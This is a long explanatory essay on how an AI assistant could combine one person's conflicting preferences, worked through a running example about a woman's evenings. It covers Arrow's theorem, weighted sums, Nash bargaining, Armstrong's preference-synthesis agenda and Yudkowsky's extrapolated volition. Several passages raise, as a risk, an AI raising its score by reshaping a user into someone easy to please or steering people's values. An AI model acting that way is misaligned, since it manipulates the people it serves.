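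People generally take longer to choose between options they value about equally, so a long pause, like a forced choice, doesn't show whether Mara is torn or nearly indifferent. Response times would be more useful if she could also say that she was torn.

The easiest approach is to ask the diner what she thinks frog's legs reveal about a kitchen. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that if a description of someone's options leaves out her motives, the description needs correcting. But the diner's answer is also behaviour, so treating it as evidence of her goals requires an assumption about how honest and self-aware she is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with trivial details such as the order of the questions. Some people changed their minds when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with them about the rational choice between gambles.

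Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. In a later attempt to get around the theorem, Armstrong takes his assumptions from the comparisons people make in their own mental models.

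Economists who try to correct people's mistakes also rely on such assumptions, often without stating them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticizes the common practice of working out what someone would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. This practice treats her as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants, and it takes the inner agent's rationality for granted. An assistant that attributed Mara's dinners to weakness of will would likewise be assuming that the part of her that wants to write is the real Mara and that her wish for company belongs to the shell. It could not have learned this from her behaviour over the thirty evenings.

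## Can the parts' preferences be combined into one ranking?

Even if an assistant knew how each of Mara's parts ranks the three evenings, majority voting would still run in a circle (book over bed, bed over dinner, dinner over book). The assistant could force a result by holding a vote between two of the evenings and then another between the winner and the third. But the evening left out of the first vote would always win. For example, if the first vote were between the book and bed, the book would win and then lose to dinner. The assistant would therefore decide Mara's evening by choosing the order of the votes.

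*Faustian Agents* (Vienneau 2010) raises this problem for anyone who ranks outcomes along several dimensions she can't compare. The title refers to Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause had already used Faust in a 1986 essay on the individual decision-maker and Arrow's theorem, the best-known result about combining rankings. Krause later called a person's method of choosing among her rankings her "character", so two people could have the same parts and differ only in character.

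Some people's overall preferences may in fact be circular. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued from experiments and theory that utility theory often can't describe people's preferences even approximately, because it requires them to be transitive. If Mara's preferences are circular, any single ranking misdescribes them, but the assistant still needs some way to choose.

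### Arrow's conditions inside one person

Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns several people's rankings of at least three options into one complete, transitive ranking, and he wanted it to meet these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings |
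| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking |
| No dictator | Nobody's ranking settles the combined ranking whatever the others want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The combined order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two |

No rule meets all four conditions. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks whether most of them still make sense when the "people" are one person's past, present and future selves. We can ask the same about parts that exist at the same time.

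Pettigrew accepts Arrow's ban on dictators because a person whose current self always had its way could never move away from her present values unless doing so served them. The ban is less compelling for parts that exist at the same moment. Someone who always put her health first would have a dictator in Arrow's sense, but she wouldn't be oppressing anybody. The better objection to her ranking is that she would give up a whole evening with friends for a trivial gain in health.

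Weak Pareto looks harder to reject, but Pettigrew offers a counterexample. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which each of them values at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. If it is a biopic, Maura values seeing it at 3 and Noni at −5. If it is a political drama, the numbers are reversed. Maura is 75% sure it's the biopic and Noni is 75% sure it's the drama, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. They both want to go, yet whichever film it turns out to be, their average enjoyment will be −1. They agree to go only because they have different beliefs about which film it is. Parts that share the same beliefs about the world, as in Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, can't reach agreement this way, so weak Pareto is safer to assume for the parts of one person than for two people.

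Unrestricted domain is natural for elections, since voters might want anything. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014) keeps the condition for individuals, partly because the same procedure ought to work for different people. It also mentions an objection by the philosopher Susan Hurley, who argued that Arrow's conditions conflict with the way evaluations depend on facts. If ambition is simply the aim of finishing the book, its ranking of the evenings follows from how many pages Mara would write on each. That ranking couldn't be reversed without changing the evenings, so a rule for Mara needn't cover the reversal. Hurley raised a similar objection to versions of the theorem that hold the rankings fixed. These objections make Arrow's result less alarming as a general statement about minds, but they don't help Mara, because she actually has the three rankings that produce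 her cycle.

### Why the third option can matter

Independence is the condition that fits a single person worst. It is different from the rule of the same name about menus, which the restaurant diner broke. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, violates it. Suppose Mara could also watch television, which all three parts rank last. With 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last, the book, dinner and bed tie at 6. Now suppose her desire for rest moves television up to second place, just below bed. Bed now wins with 6 points, while the book and dinner have 5 each, even though no part has changed its order of those three evenings.

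Pettigrew sees some sense in this. If the part that wants rest ranks television between bed and dinner, it probably prefers bed to dinner by a wider margin than the shorter list suggested. Voters can exploit the Borda count by misreporting their rankings, but he thinks a person's selves mostly can't, because the rule would use their real preferences. To influence the result, a self would have to try to change what it prefers. An assistant, however, has to rely partly on what Mara tells it, and at noon she has good reason to exaggerate how little she will care about dinner.

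Counting the options in between is still a crude way to measure how strongly a part prefers something, because the count depends on which options are listed. Arrow used rankings because he doubted that anyone could put different people's strengths of preference on one scale. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) attributes that restriction to logical positivism, a philosophy whose followers distrusted claims that observation can't check, and calls the independence condition "an unfortunate idea". The case for ignoring strength of preference is even weaker within one person, because Mara compares the strength of her own wishes all the time, even if she does it badly.

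### Parts with nothing to say

One way to try to avoid the theorem is to let each part leave some pairs of options unranked. Ambition, for example, may have no view on which friend Mara should see. Binder allows this and requires the combined ranking to follow a part's preference on any pair that no other part ranks.

Even this modest requirement can make the combined ranking circular. Suppose there are four possible evenings, A, B, C and D. Ambition prefers A to B and C to D, companionship prefers B to C and D to A, and neither has any other preference. Neither part opposes the other's preferences, so the combined ranking puts A above B, B above C, C above D and D above A.

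Binder also tried a weaker requirement, that for every pair of options, at least one part can decide between them when the others have no preference. If the combined preference must also be transitive, and extra support for an option can't count against it, a single part determines all of the person's preferences. She prefers whatever that part prefers and has no preference where it has none.

The parts' preferences can be combined if we assume Binder's condition, that whenever one part prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, some part prefers A to C. One option then ranks above another when at least one part prefers it and none prefers the other. Wentworth's committee with vetoes uses much the same rule to accept changes. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar standard for judging welfare from choices, in which one option is better than another only if the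 person never chooses the second when she could have the first.

Mara's three parts satisfy Binder's condition, but the unanimity rule doesn't rank any of her evenings above another, because for any two evenings, one part prefers the first and another prefers the second. If all three parts oppose an evening of cleaning the oven, that is a good reason to rule it out, but unanimity can't resolve disagreements between the parts.

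### Adding up strengths

Suppose instead that we can measure how strongly each part wants each evening. These scores keep the parts' original rankings:

| Part | Book | Dinner | Bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Companionship | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Rest | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Bed wins, followed by dinner and the book. The circle has gone, because totals are numbers and numbers can't run in a circle.

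But suppose we split Mara's ambition into two parts, a wish to finish the book and a wish to be admired for it, and give each the scores that ambition had. The totals for the book, dinner and bed become 23, 14 and 20, so she writes. If we instead split companionship the same way, into affection for her friends and a fear of missing out, the totals are 16, 24 and 15, and she goes to dinner. Mara has the same wishes in all three descriptions. Since her behaviour doesn't reveal how many parts she has, whoever lists the parts can change which option ranks first by dividing her wishes differently.

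Two halves of ambition should share its points, so that each gives the book 5 and bed 2.5. The totals then stay at 13, 14 and 15. But this works only if we already know how much ambition as a whole should count. Most of the rules people have proposed try either to do without that knowledge or to get it from somewhere else.

### Where the weights come from

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Critch and Russell explain in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), when the parties share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. So if a person's parts share the same beliefs and she never passes up a chance to help one part without hurting another, she will act as if she were adding up their utilities with fixed weights.

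Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. Giving ambition twice the weight of the other parts has the same effect as listing it twice. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal.

One way to set the weights is to rescale each part's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 10, as in the table. Pettigrew objects that this makes a person's preferences depend on her imagination, because imagining better and better possibilities lowers the scores of everything she could actually have. Suppose Mara's ambition imagines winning a great literary prize, which it wants twice as much as a good evening's writing. After rescaling, its scores for the book, dinner and bed fall to 5, 0 and 2.5. The totals become 8, 14 and 12.5, so imagining the prize leads Mara to go out to dinner.

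Rescaling by variance gives each part's scores the same spread, measured across all the options and not only the best and worst. For the three evenings in the table, bed still ranks first. Adding options can still change the result, and like rescaling by range, the method gives a passing whim as much influence as a lifelong project.

Pettigrew himself suggests asking the person to compare differences. In his example, a woman named Aneri expects to value conformity more if she joins the police. After joining, she might judge that her liking for some outcome has grown by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two such judgements put her earlier and later utilities on one scale.

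Aneri can do this because she remembers what she used to want. Mara has never been only her ambition, but she can say whether another three pages matter more to her than an evening with her friends. Mara herself makes this comparison, and her answer may be different at noon than at nine. Comparing the strength of preferences is therefore easier within one person than between people, but it again raises the question of which of her judgements to trust.

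### Bargaining

John Nash's bargaining solution combines the parts' preferences without comparing how strong they are. For each possible agreement, it multiplies together each part's gain over what that part would get with no agreement, then picks the agreement with the largest product. If we multiplied all of ambition's scores by ten, every product would be ten times as large and the same agreement would win.

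Suppose Mara's parts are bargaining over thirty evenings, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. The product of their scores is largest with seven evenings of writing, eleven dinners and twelve early nights. Over the month, ambition gets 130 points, companionship 131 and rest 164, for a total of 425. Maximizing the total instead would mean thirty early nights and 450 points, with none for companionship.

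It is hard to say what happens if the parts fail to agree. Mara's parts can't go their separate ways as two countries can when treaty talks fail, and she will spend the evening somehow. If failure means the evening she would have had without help, the part that usually gets its way starts from a strong position and keeps much of its advantage in the bargain. Splitting a part changes the result here too, because listing ambition twice puts its gain into the product twice.

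De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, use a form of bargaining that needs only rankings. Each self gives an option one point for every available option that it ranks lower, and the person picks the option whose lowest score is highest. They offer this rule as an explanation of two common habits, favoring an option once a clearly worse one is added and favoring a compromise. Suppose flat A is near better schools and flat B is closer to work, and people choose each about equally often. Now add flat C, which has worse schools than either and a commute between theirs. B beats C on both counts, and in experiments of this kind most people then choose B. The rule also picks B, which scores 1 for schools and 2 for its commute, while A scores 0 for its commute and C scores 0 for schools. If C instead has the shortest commute and the worst schools, B is the compromise, and the rule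 picks it again.

The rule gives a tie for Mara's three parts, since each way of spending the evening is some part's last choice. De Clippel and Eliaz concentrate on two selves because they assume that people can attend to only a few considerations at once. If Mara forgot that she was tired, the rule would choose the book. If she forgot her friends, it would choose bed, and if she forgot her ambition, it would choose dinner. This may well be how people choose when they are torn, but an assistant shouldn't copy a rule whose result depends on which consideration she forgot.

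### Selves who don't exist yet

Pettigrew proposes a rule for making decisions when one's values change. For each way the future might go, a person takes a weighted average of the utilities of the selves she would have in that future. She then uses her present beliefs to find the choice with the highest expected average. Pettigrew treats beliefs and utilities differently because a later self would have a complaint if she considered only what she wants now, but not if she used her best current estimate of the facts.

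Aneri's choice can also determine which future self she will have. Suppose she rates a conservation job at 8 and a police job at 3. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same, but if she joins the police, she will come to rate that job at 9. If her present and future selves have equal weight, the conservation job scores 8 and the police job scores 6, the average of 3 and 9. If her future self counts nine times as much as her present one, the police job scores 8.4 and ranks first.

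Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to set such weights. The question is more pressing for an AI that can influence people, because if it gave most of the weight to Mara's future selves, it could raise its score by turning her into someone easy to please.

### When the parts make bets

Harsanyi's result requires shared beliefs. Critch and Russell study what happens when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They don't care about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, they each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

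A robot with fixed weights can't carry out that policy. With equal weights, it would always split the cake, because splitting is worth a total of 40 and giving one person the whole cake is worth 30. To settle the bet, it has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot sees. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so her weight is now nine times his. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting it is worth 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

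Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy works like this, so the party that predicts events better gains influence over time, and small differences add up. If one party assigns 60% probability to what happens each evening and the other assigns 50%, then after ten evenings the ratio of the better predictor's weight to the other's is about six times what it was at the start. Critch thinks something similar could happen within one person. If someone were roughly following such a policy for several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, a shift towards one of them might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

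Kulveit and Hadshar welcome the theorem as a partial solution but find it "somewhat cruel", since a part's values could disappear merely because it had a worse model of the world. Suppose the part of Mara that wants company also expects her friends to be delighted to see her, but they are often distracted. Under Critch's rule, each disappointing dinner would reduce both her confidence about the next one and the weight given to her wish for company. It would be more sensible to correct her expectation without giving the wish less weight.

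There is also a more basic reason not to apply the rule to one person. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces 30 points in total, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob accept the bet because each expects to win, which is the same kind of agreement as Maura and Noni's about the film. Two strangers may be entitled to make that bet, but if Alice and Bob were parts of Mara, she would always end up with 10 points fewer than if they had split the cake.

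The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but parts with access to the same memories could usually pool what they know. Pettigrew's rule avoids the problem by using the person's present beliefs for all her selves.

Kulveit and Hadshar don't expect social choice theory to contain a complete answer either. The research they know of usually assumes shared beliefs, and leaves out limited reasoning power and changing preferences. They think markets might be part of a solution, with each value charged for the computation it uses. But values that need little computation could then get a larger share, and complicated ones might be pushed to become simpler.

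### Is there anyone to be fair to?

Thirty early nights would be a bad month for Mara, but the schedule would be unfair to her desire for company only if that desire were someone in its own right. Nations have a further reason to compromise, because the other side can refuse to cooperate and instead build its own AI system. A neglected wish can't do that, though it can make Mara miserable or distracted.

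Most of the apparent unfairness in that month comes from a mistake in the scores, which treat the thirtieth early night as worth as much as the first. If each early night were worth less than the last, and Mara missed her friends more with each week apart, adding up the scores would itself produce a month with both early nights and time with friends. The assistant might also be unsure how much her friendships matter to her, and friendships are hard to repair after years of neglect. These are good reasons to protect a part that keeps losing, and they all concern what is good for Mara. A rule such as Nash's can be useful as insurance against misjudging what is good for her, even if her parts have no rights.

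The case for fairness is stronger between selves at different times. Mara at seventy will have to live with what Mara at thirty decided, and she can't object until it is too late. Even someone who rejects Parfit's view of persons as a series of selves can accept that a young woman shouldn't ignore what she will want when she is old.

For parts that exist at the same time, a sensible test is whether a rule gives the same result when we describe one wish as two. Adding the parts' preferences passes if the two halves share the original weight. Majority voting fails, as does any method that gives every part the same scale, and Nash's product fails if each half enters as a full party. Equal treatment is a reasonable default between people because we know how many there are and have reason to think that each matters equally, but we know neither about Mara's parts. An assistant would do better to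 ask her how much the book matters compared with her friends, and to ask more than once, since she may answer differently when she is tired.

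## How could an AI build one utility function from partial preferences?

Since behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes, an AI might look at how she thinks instead. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that result, proposed a procedure that starts from the small comparisons people make in their heads and ends with one utility function per person. People would decide what counts as a preference and how to combine preferences, and the AI would do most of the inferring. Armstrong gave the procedure at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that readers mostly argued about how to combine the preferences, but he thought finding them mattered more.

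### Finding the pieces

An AI would build the utility function from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. In each one, a person compares two situations that differ in a single respect, using a mental model that leaves out most of the world. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Mara might think it would be better to finish her chapter tonight than not, without considering her friends or how tired she will be tomorrow. Each partial preference also has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels it.

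The procedure gets round the theorem by using the comparisons people make in their heads, which can differ even between two people who behave identically. But nothing in the brain shows that these comparisons are the person's preferences. We could instead count whatever gives the person pleasure, or only what they approve of after reflection. Armstrong acknowledges that the definition is a choice the universe doesn't force on us. It favours Mara's wish for company, which counts as her preference even when she disapproves of it.

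Mara has only one or two of these comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI has to find out what she would think if someone asked. Asking is risky, because a question can create a new preference, and a long conversation can create an extreme one. Armstrong therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", which are questions short enough to barely change her state of mind. For example, the AI could ask "Would you be glad if the chapter were finished by morning?" but couldn't tell her a long story about a novelist who died friendless. The questions may concern strange situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, but those answers get less weight because nobody has experience of such things. Armstrong also wants to remove any incentive for the AI to steer her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

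This only partly answers Kulveit's worry that the choice of question can favour one part of a person. Questions about tomorrow's pride, her friends and her tiredness would all be acceptable one-step hypotheticals. Armstrong's definition counts her answers to all such questions, so it avoids choosing between them. But there would be millions of questions, so the AI would have to guess nearly all the answers.

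The AI also has to work out what her thoughts refer to, a task known as symbol grounding. If the AI can reliably predict from some pattern in Mara's brain whether her friends are in the room, Armstrong would say that the pattern stands for her friends. The match needn't be exact. In ordinary life, seeing friends goes together with hearing their voices, laughing and leaving the house, so it matters little which of these the AI picks. Armstrong calls such a cluster a "web of connotations".

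### Adding the pieces up

Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations she has never considered. A fear of that alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The AI then puts the results on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises. For example, a generous person with murderous urges might do charity work and play violent video games.

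Meta-preferences change the weights in this sum rather than adding terms to it. The earlier scores for the book, dinner and bed were 10, 0 and 5 from ambition; 3, 10 and 0 from companionship; and 0, 4 and 10 from rest. Suppose ambition starts with a weight of 2 and the others with 1, and Mara wishes she cared less about success.

| Weight of ambition | Book | Dinner | Bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (before the meta-preference) | 23 | 14 | 20 |
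| 1 (the meta-preference halves it) | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.5 (a stronger meta-preference) | 8 | 14 | 12.5 |

Mara writes in the first case, goes to bed in the second and goes to dinner in the third. She writes whenever ambition's weight is above 1.4 and goes to dinner whenever it is below 0.8. The AI therefore has to know how much less ambitious Mara would like to be, and few people could say.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot also dislikes leaving objects on a conveyor belt, but has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. This meta-preference has a small weight compared with the rewards at stake, but the preferences about the belt have even smaller weights, so it removes the belt from the robot's utility function altogether. A meta-preference can also be too weak to override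 a preference. Armstrong says that a vague wish to live up to some formal standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person.

Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity separately. Wanting to understand black holes yourself is different from wanting somebody to understand them, and Mara likewise wants to write her book herself. Suppose a ghostwritten version would score 10 for quality and 1 for being her own work, while her own version would score 5 on each. Adding the scores favours the ghostwritten version by 11 to 10. He suggests that a smoothed minimum may suit identity preferences better, because it depends mostly on the lowest score. One such formula, −ln(*e*^−*x* + *e*^−*y*), gives the ghostwritten book about 1 and Mara's own about 4.3.

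A person may also have preferences about the procedure. In the toy model, the robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question, and it wants uncertain preferences to count for less, so Armstrong subtracts each weight's standard deviation from its average. Suppose Mara's desire for rest comes and goes during the day, giving it an average weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. This rule would cut its weight to 0.4. With ambition and companionship both at 1, the book, dinner and bed would then score 13, 11.6 and 9, and she would write. The rule lowers the weight of any wish that depends on the time of day.

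At this stage, Armstrong accepts preferences about how to combine the partial preferences, such as giving extra weight to simple ones, but not preferences about the result, such as wanting the final function to be simple. He also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because she thinks it will make her happy and respected, the AI counts her wishes for happiness and respect, and steers her away if she is wrong about the person.

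### Is a utility function the right thing to build?

Armstrong concedes that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants one mainly because it is stable. He expects people to become able to modify their own minds, and thinks that those whose preferences don't fit a utility function will keep losing things they value until their preferences fit one. He would therefore rather choose the function carefully now than let people drift towards one that nobody chose. A utility function is also easy to transfer from one agent to another.

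The claim about losses is too strong, because Petersen proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. If Mara's book and her friendships are incommensurable, the procedure will still produce an exchange rate between them, but that rate won't come from her.

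### Vague concepts and missing facts

Wei Dai, an early critic of the agenda, doubted that an AI could extend partial preferences to new situations. For example, Dai values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could extend the preferences, and Dai replied that this was a hard philosophical problem. Dai would rather work out what people do when they philosophize and teach that to an AI. Armstrong agreed that machine learning wasn't yet up to the task, but thought the problem belonged to the earlier stage of symbol grounding.

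Moving the problem to an earlier stage doesn't make it easier. Suppose Mara could spend her evenings talking to an AI companion that remembers everything she says and makes her laugh. Her wish for company developed when laughter and affection came from human beings, and the companion offers them without a human being. Asking her which part she values may not help if she has never thought about it. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that people's values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really difficult. He advises being wary of futures in which our moral categories break down, because he thinks a large loss is more likely there than a large gain.

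Charlie Steiner argued that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some description of them. Once the designers have chosen a model of Mara and a procedure for learning from her, she has no further "actual preferences" that the AI could check its answer against. Armstrong accepted this and said it was one reason he wrote of synthesizing a utility function rather than learning one.

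Without a fact to check the function against, it is hard to say what would count as a mistake. Armstrong answers that people also have general standards that don't fit easily into the sum, and that they can use these to reject a result. For instance, they might appoint someone to inspect the finished function before an AI acts on it. An inspector would catch a function that would lead the AI to kill everyone, but would be much less useful for deciding whether Mara's ambition should have a weight of 1.3 or 1.5, even though that difference determines whether she writes or goes to bed.

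### Do the details matter?

Armstrong's procedure involves many choices that could have been made differently, and he hopes that most of them don't matter much. He wants the function to be adequate rather than elegant, and thinks any reasonable version would avoid disaster. One such disaster would be an AI ending all close human relationships because they sometimes cause pain. We can see that most people's partial preferences oppose total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see it too.

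One reader objected that the combining procedure is separate from the AI, so the AI's intelligence can't make up for a bad procedure. Armstrong replied that he was assuming a good ideal procedure and arguing only that a smart AI could approximate it without making errors that people would recognize. His argument therefore doesn't help us judge whether the ideal procedure is good.

The toy model shows how a default can produce odd results. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere. Armstrong's method fills in the missing preference by giving the two groups of situations the same average value. As he points out, this gives an egg at the start of the belt a positive value for no good reason. This error and a change in Mara's evening are both small, but an AI that managed her evenings for years would repeat such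 an error hundreds of times.

Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when researchers stopped designing features by hand and used bigger models with more computing power, and Steiner suspects learning values may be similar. Steiner also trusts the procedure less with each added layer of meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous in practice.

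The level at which a preference is described also matters. Today, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep her organs as they are behave the same way. But if machines could replace organs, the first might happily accept them, while the second would refuse. In the discussion that followed, another commenter suggested that an AI could list the plausible ways of extending a person's values, find cases where they disagree, and ask her about those. This is a sensible approach for the AI companion, as long as Mara can picture the case. Steiner doubted that people's answers about very unfamiliar futures would be reliable.

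### When meta-preferences form a loop

Armstrong's method requires an order among meta-preferences, so that each one refers only to those below it. Without this order, a meta-preference can strengthen itself. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a rule that favours simple preferences would strengthen it. Armstrong leaves some self-referential cases unsolved, such as the common tendency to reject any account of one's values that comes from outside. This case leads him to consider whether an AI should steer people towards accepting its account of their values.

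Kulveit and Hadshar think that simple attempts to use meta-preferences only move the conflict up a level. A person's preferences and meta-preferences can settle into many stable combinations, perhaps infinitely many. Suppose Mara's ambition and her desire for companionship each come with a wish that the other counted for less. In every round, each loses half of the other's current weight, but neither can fall below zero. If ambition starts at 1.2 and companionship at 1, the weights become 0.7 and 0.4, then 0.5 and 0.05, and then ambition stays at 0.475 while companionship stays at zero. If the starting weights are swapped, ambition falls to zero instead. The result therefore depends on a small difference in the starting weights, which could come from measuring them at noon rather than at nine o'clock.

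Steiner doesn't mind that there are several stable outcomes, and finds it "wild to expect otherwise". Steiner argues that any process said to have only one must favour it at some point, and that many of the outcomes may be good. Kulveit replies that the number of outcomes matters less than the danger of setting up a process one doesn't understand, which will probably end somewhere bad.

Both points seem right. Mara could reasonably accept a life that leans towards her book or towards her friends. But the process above leads to neither, because it removes one wish completely, and anyone who had studied the rule would have predicted this. Armstrong's ordering would stop the process after one round, while she still had both wishes.

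### Yudkowsky's idealized person

An older proposal handles inner conflict by using the wishes of an improved version of the person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree. The proposal is mainly about humanity as a whole, but Yudkowsky explains it using the example of one man, Fred.

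Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve. He also believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The AI first determines which of his desires Fred would want it to count, and then what he wants.

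Armstrong's procedure would keep Fred's hatred in the sum unless his meta-preferences were strong enough to cancel it, and Armstrong accepts that an evil person would get an evil utility function. Yudkowsky's proposal handles Fred better but may handle Mara worse. If the version of her that it consults disowns her wish for company, as she partly does at noon, the wish could be left out entirely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, lists greater self-control among the improvements and notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

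Yudkowsky uses the term "muddle" for cases in which a person would complain whatever she got. Someone might not want a banana if she had one, but be indignant if she didn't. When a person's wishes are too muddled or too hard to predict, a young AI should leave the matter open or ask its programmers. An example on Arbital is someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings run in a circle, as Mara's do under majority voting. A helper could treat Mara reasonably in several ways without a complete utility function. It could give her what she would choose from all three at once, or what she would enjoy most. It could also explain the circle and ask again, or let her choose and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

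Armstrong thinks the process of idealizing a person could settle on something terrible. He also distrusts the related idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her preferences until they fit together, because the easiest way to reach it is to have very few preferences, or none that are strong. If very different people ended up with similar values, he would take that as a sign that the process had thrown away most of what they cared about. Yudkowsky didn't expect a single answer and was content with any of several consistent endpoints if they turned out to be satisfactory.

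### From preferences to concepts

Armstrong later concentrated on the problem that Dai had raised. In 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman were running Aligned AI, a company that worked on how to extend values to new situations. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong called solving this problem "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. When a commenter on his announcement of the company, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, said the idea sounded like Yudkowsky's, Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky extrapolates the person, while he extrapolates the concepts that the person's values depend on. He said his approach doesn't require a theory of human psychology.

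Armstrong described an early experiment to Filan in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI is rewarded for images of smiling people, all of which have the word "happy" written on them. It is then shown images in which the face and the word don't match. Armstrong's company published a benchmark on which an AI has to notice this split and produce both possible goals, one about faces and one about text. This carries out a small part of the 2019 plan, extending a goal to new cases, but uses pictures rather than anyone's mental models. Armstrong told Filan that human values have no "true essence" for us to discover, so no theory guarantees that extending them will succeed or that it will fail.

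When several extensions remain plausible, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose Mara has 24 free hours a month, a visit to friends takes three hours, and a conversation with the AI companion takes one. One reading of her wish for company counts only visits, and the other counts visits and conversations equally. Maximizing the sum of the two scores gives her 24 conversations and no visits. Maximizing the sum of their logarithms gives her six of each, because a score near zero on either reading sharply lowers the total. This is a form of Nash's bargaining rule, applied to interpretations of one wish instead of to parts of a person. He calls it a placeholder, and it fails when two readings are direct opposites.

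Some work from 2026 relates to individual steps of Armstrong's original agenda. Flanigan and Si's model is meant to represent the conflict within a person, whereas Armstrong would add the conflicting preferences together. *Constructive Alignment* is closer to his treatment of meta-preferences, but it proposes only to measure the disagreement between layers of preference, not to set weights with it. Most work on combining preferences deals with disagreements between people. For example, Aaron Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, which began in August 2026, teaches preference cycles, Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's method as ways to understand how AI developers turn feedback from many people into one objective.

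## Should an AI side with the reflective part against the impulsive part?

Somebody has to judge how to weigh Mara's wishes, and her own judgement changes between noon and nine. An obvious suggestion is to favour her noon judgement, because she was reflecting then. She was considering the whole evening, free of any immediate impulse, whereas at nine she is reacting to a message on her phone.

The time of day doesn't settle which judgement is reflective, though. She might have made the noon request in a burst of enthusiasm after an email from her editor, and the nine o'clock one after twenty minutes of thought. Even if the usual description is right and she was calmer at noon, it isn't obvious that an assistant should follow the noon request.

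### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the best-known defence of the reflective side. It describes three addicts who all crave a drug. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. Another is happy to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

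Frankfurt calls a wish like the first addict's a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict identifies himself with one of his desires, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will. On this view, an AI would serve the addict by helping him abstain, but would serve only the craving if it fetched the drug. This gives the AI no such reason to refuse the happy addict.

Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so including it in the conflict only adds another competing desire. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need backing too. Frankfurt had answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because if she can refuse to ask about higher orders, she could have stopped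 at her first-order desires.

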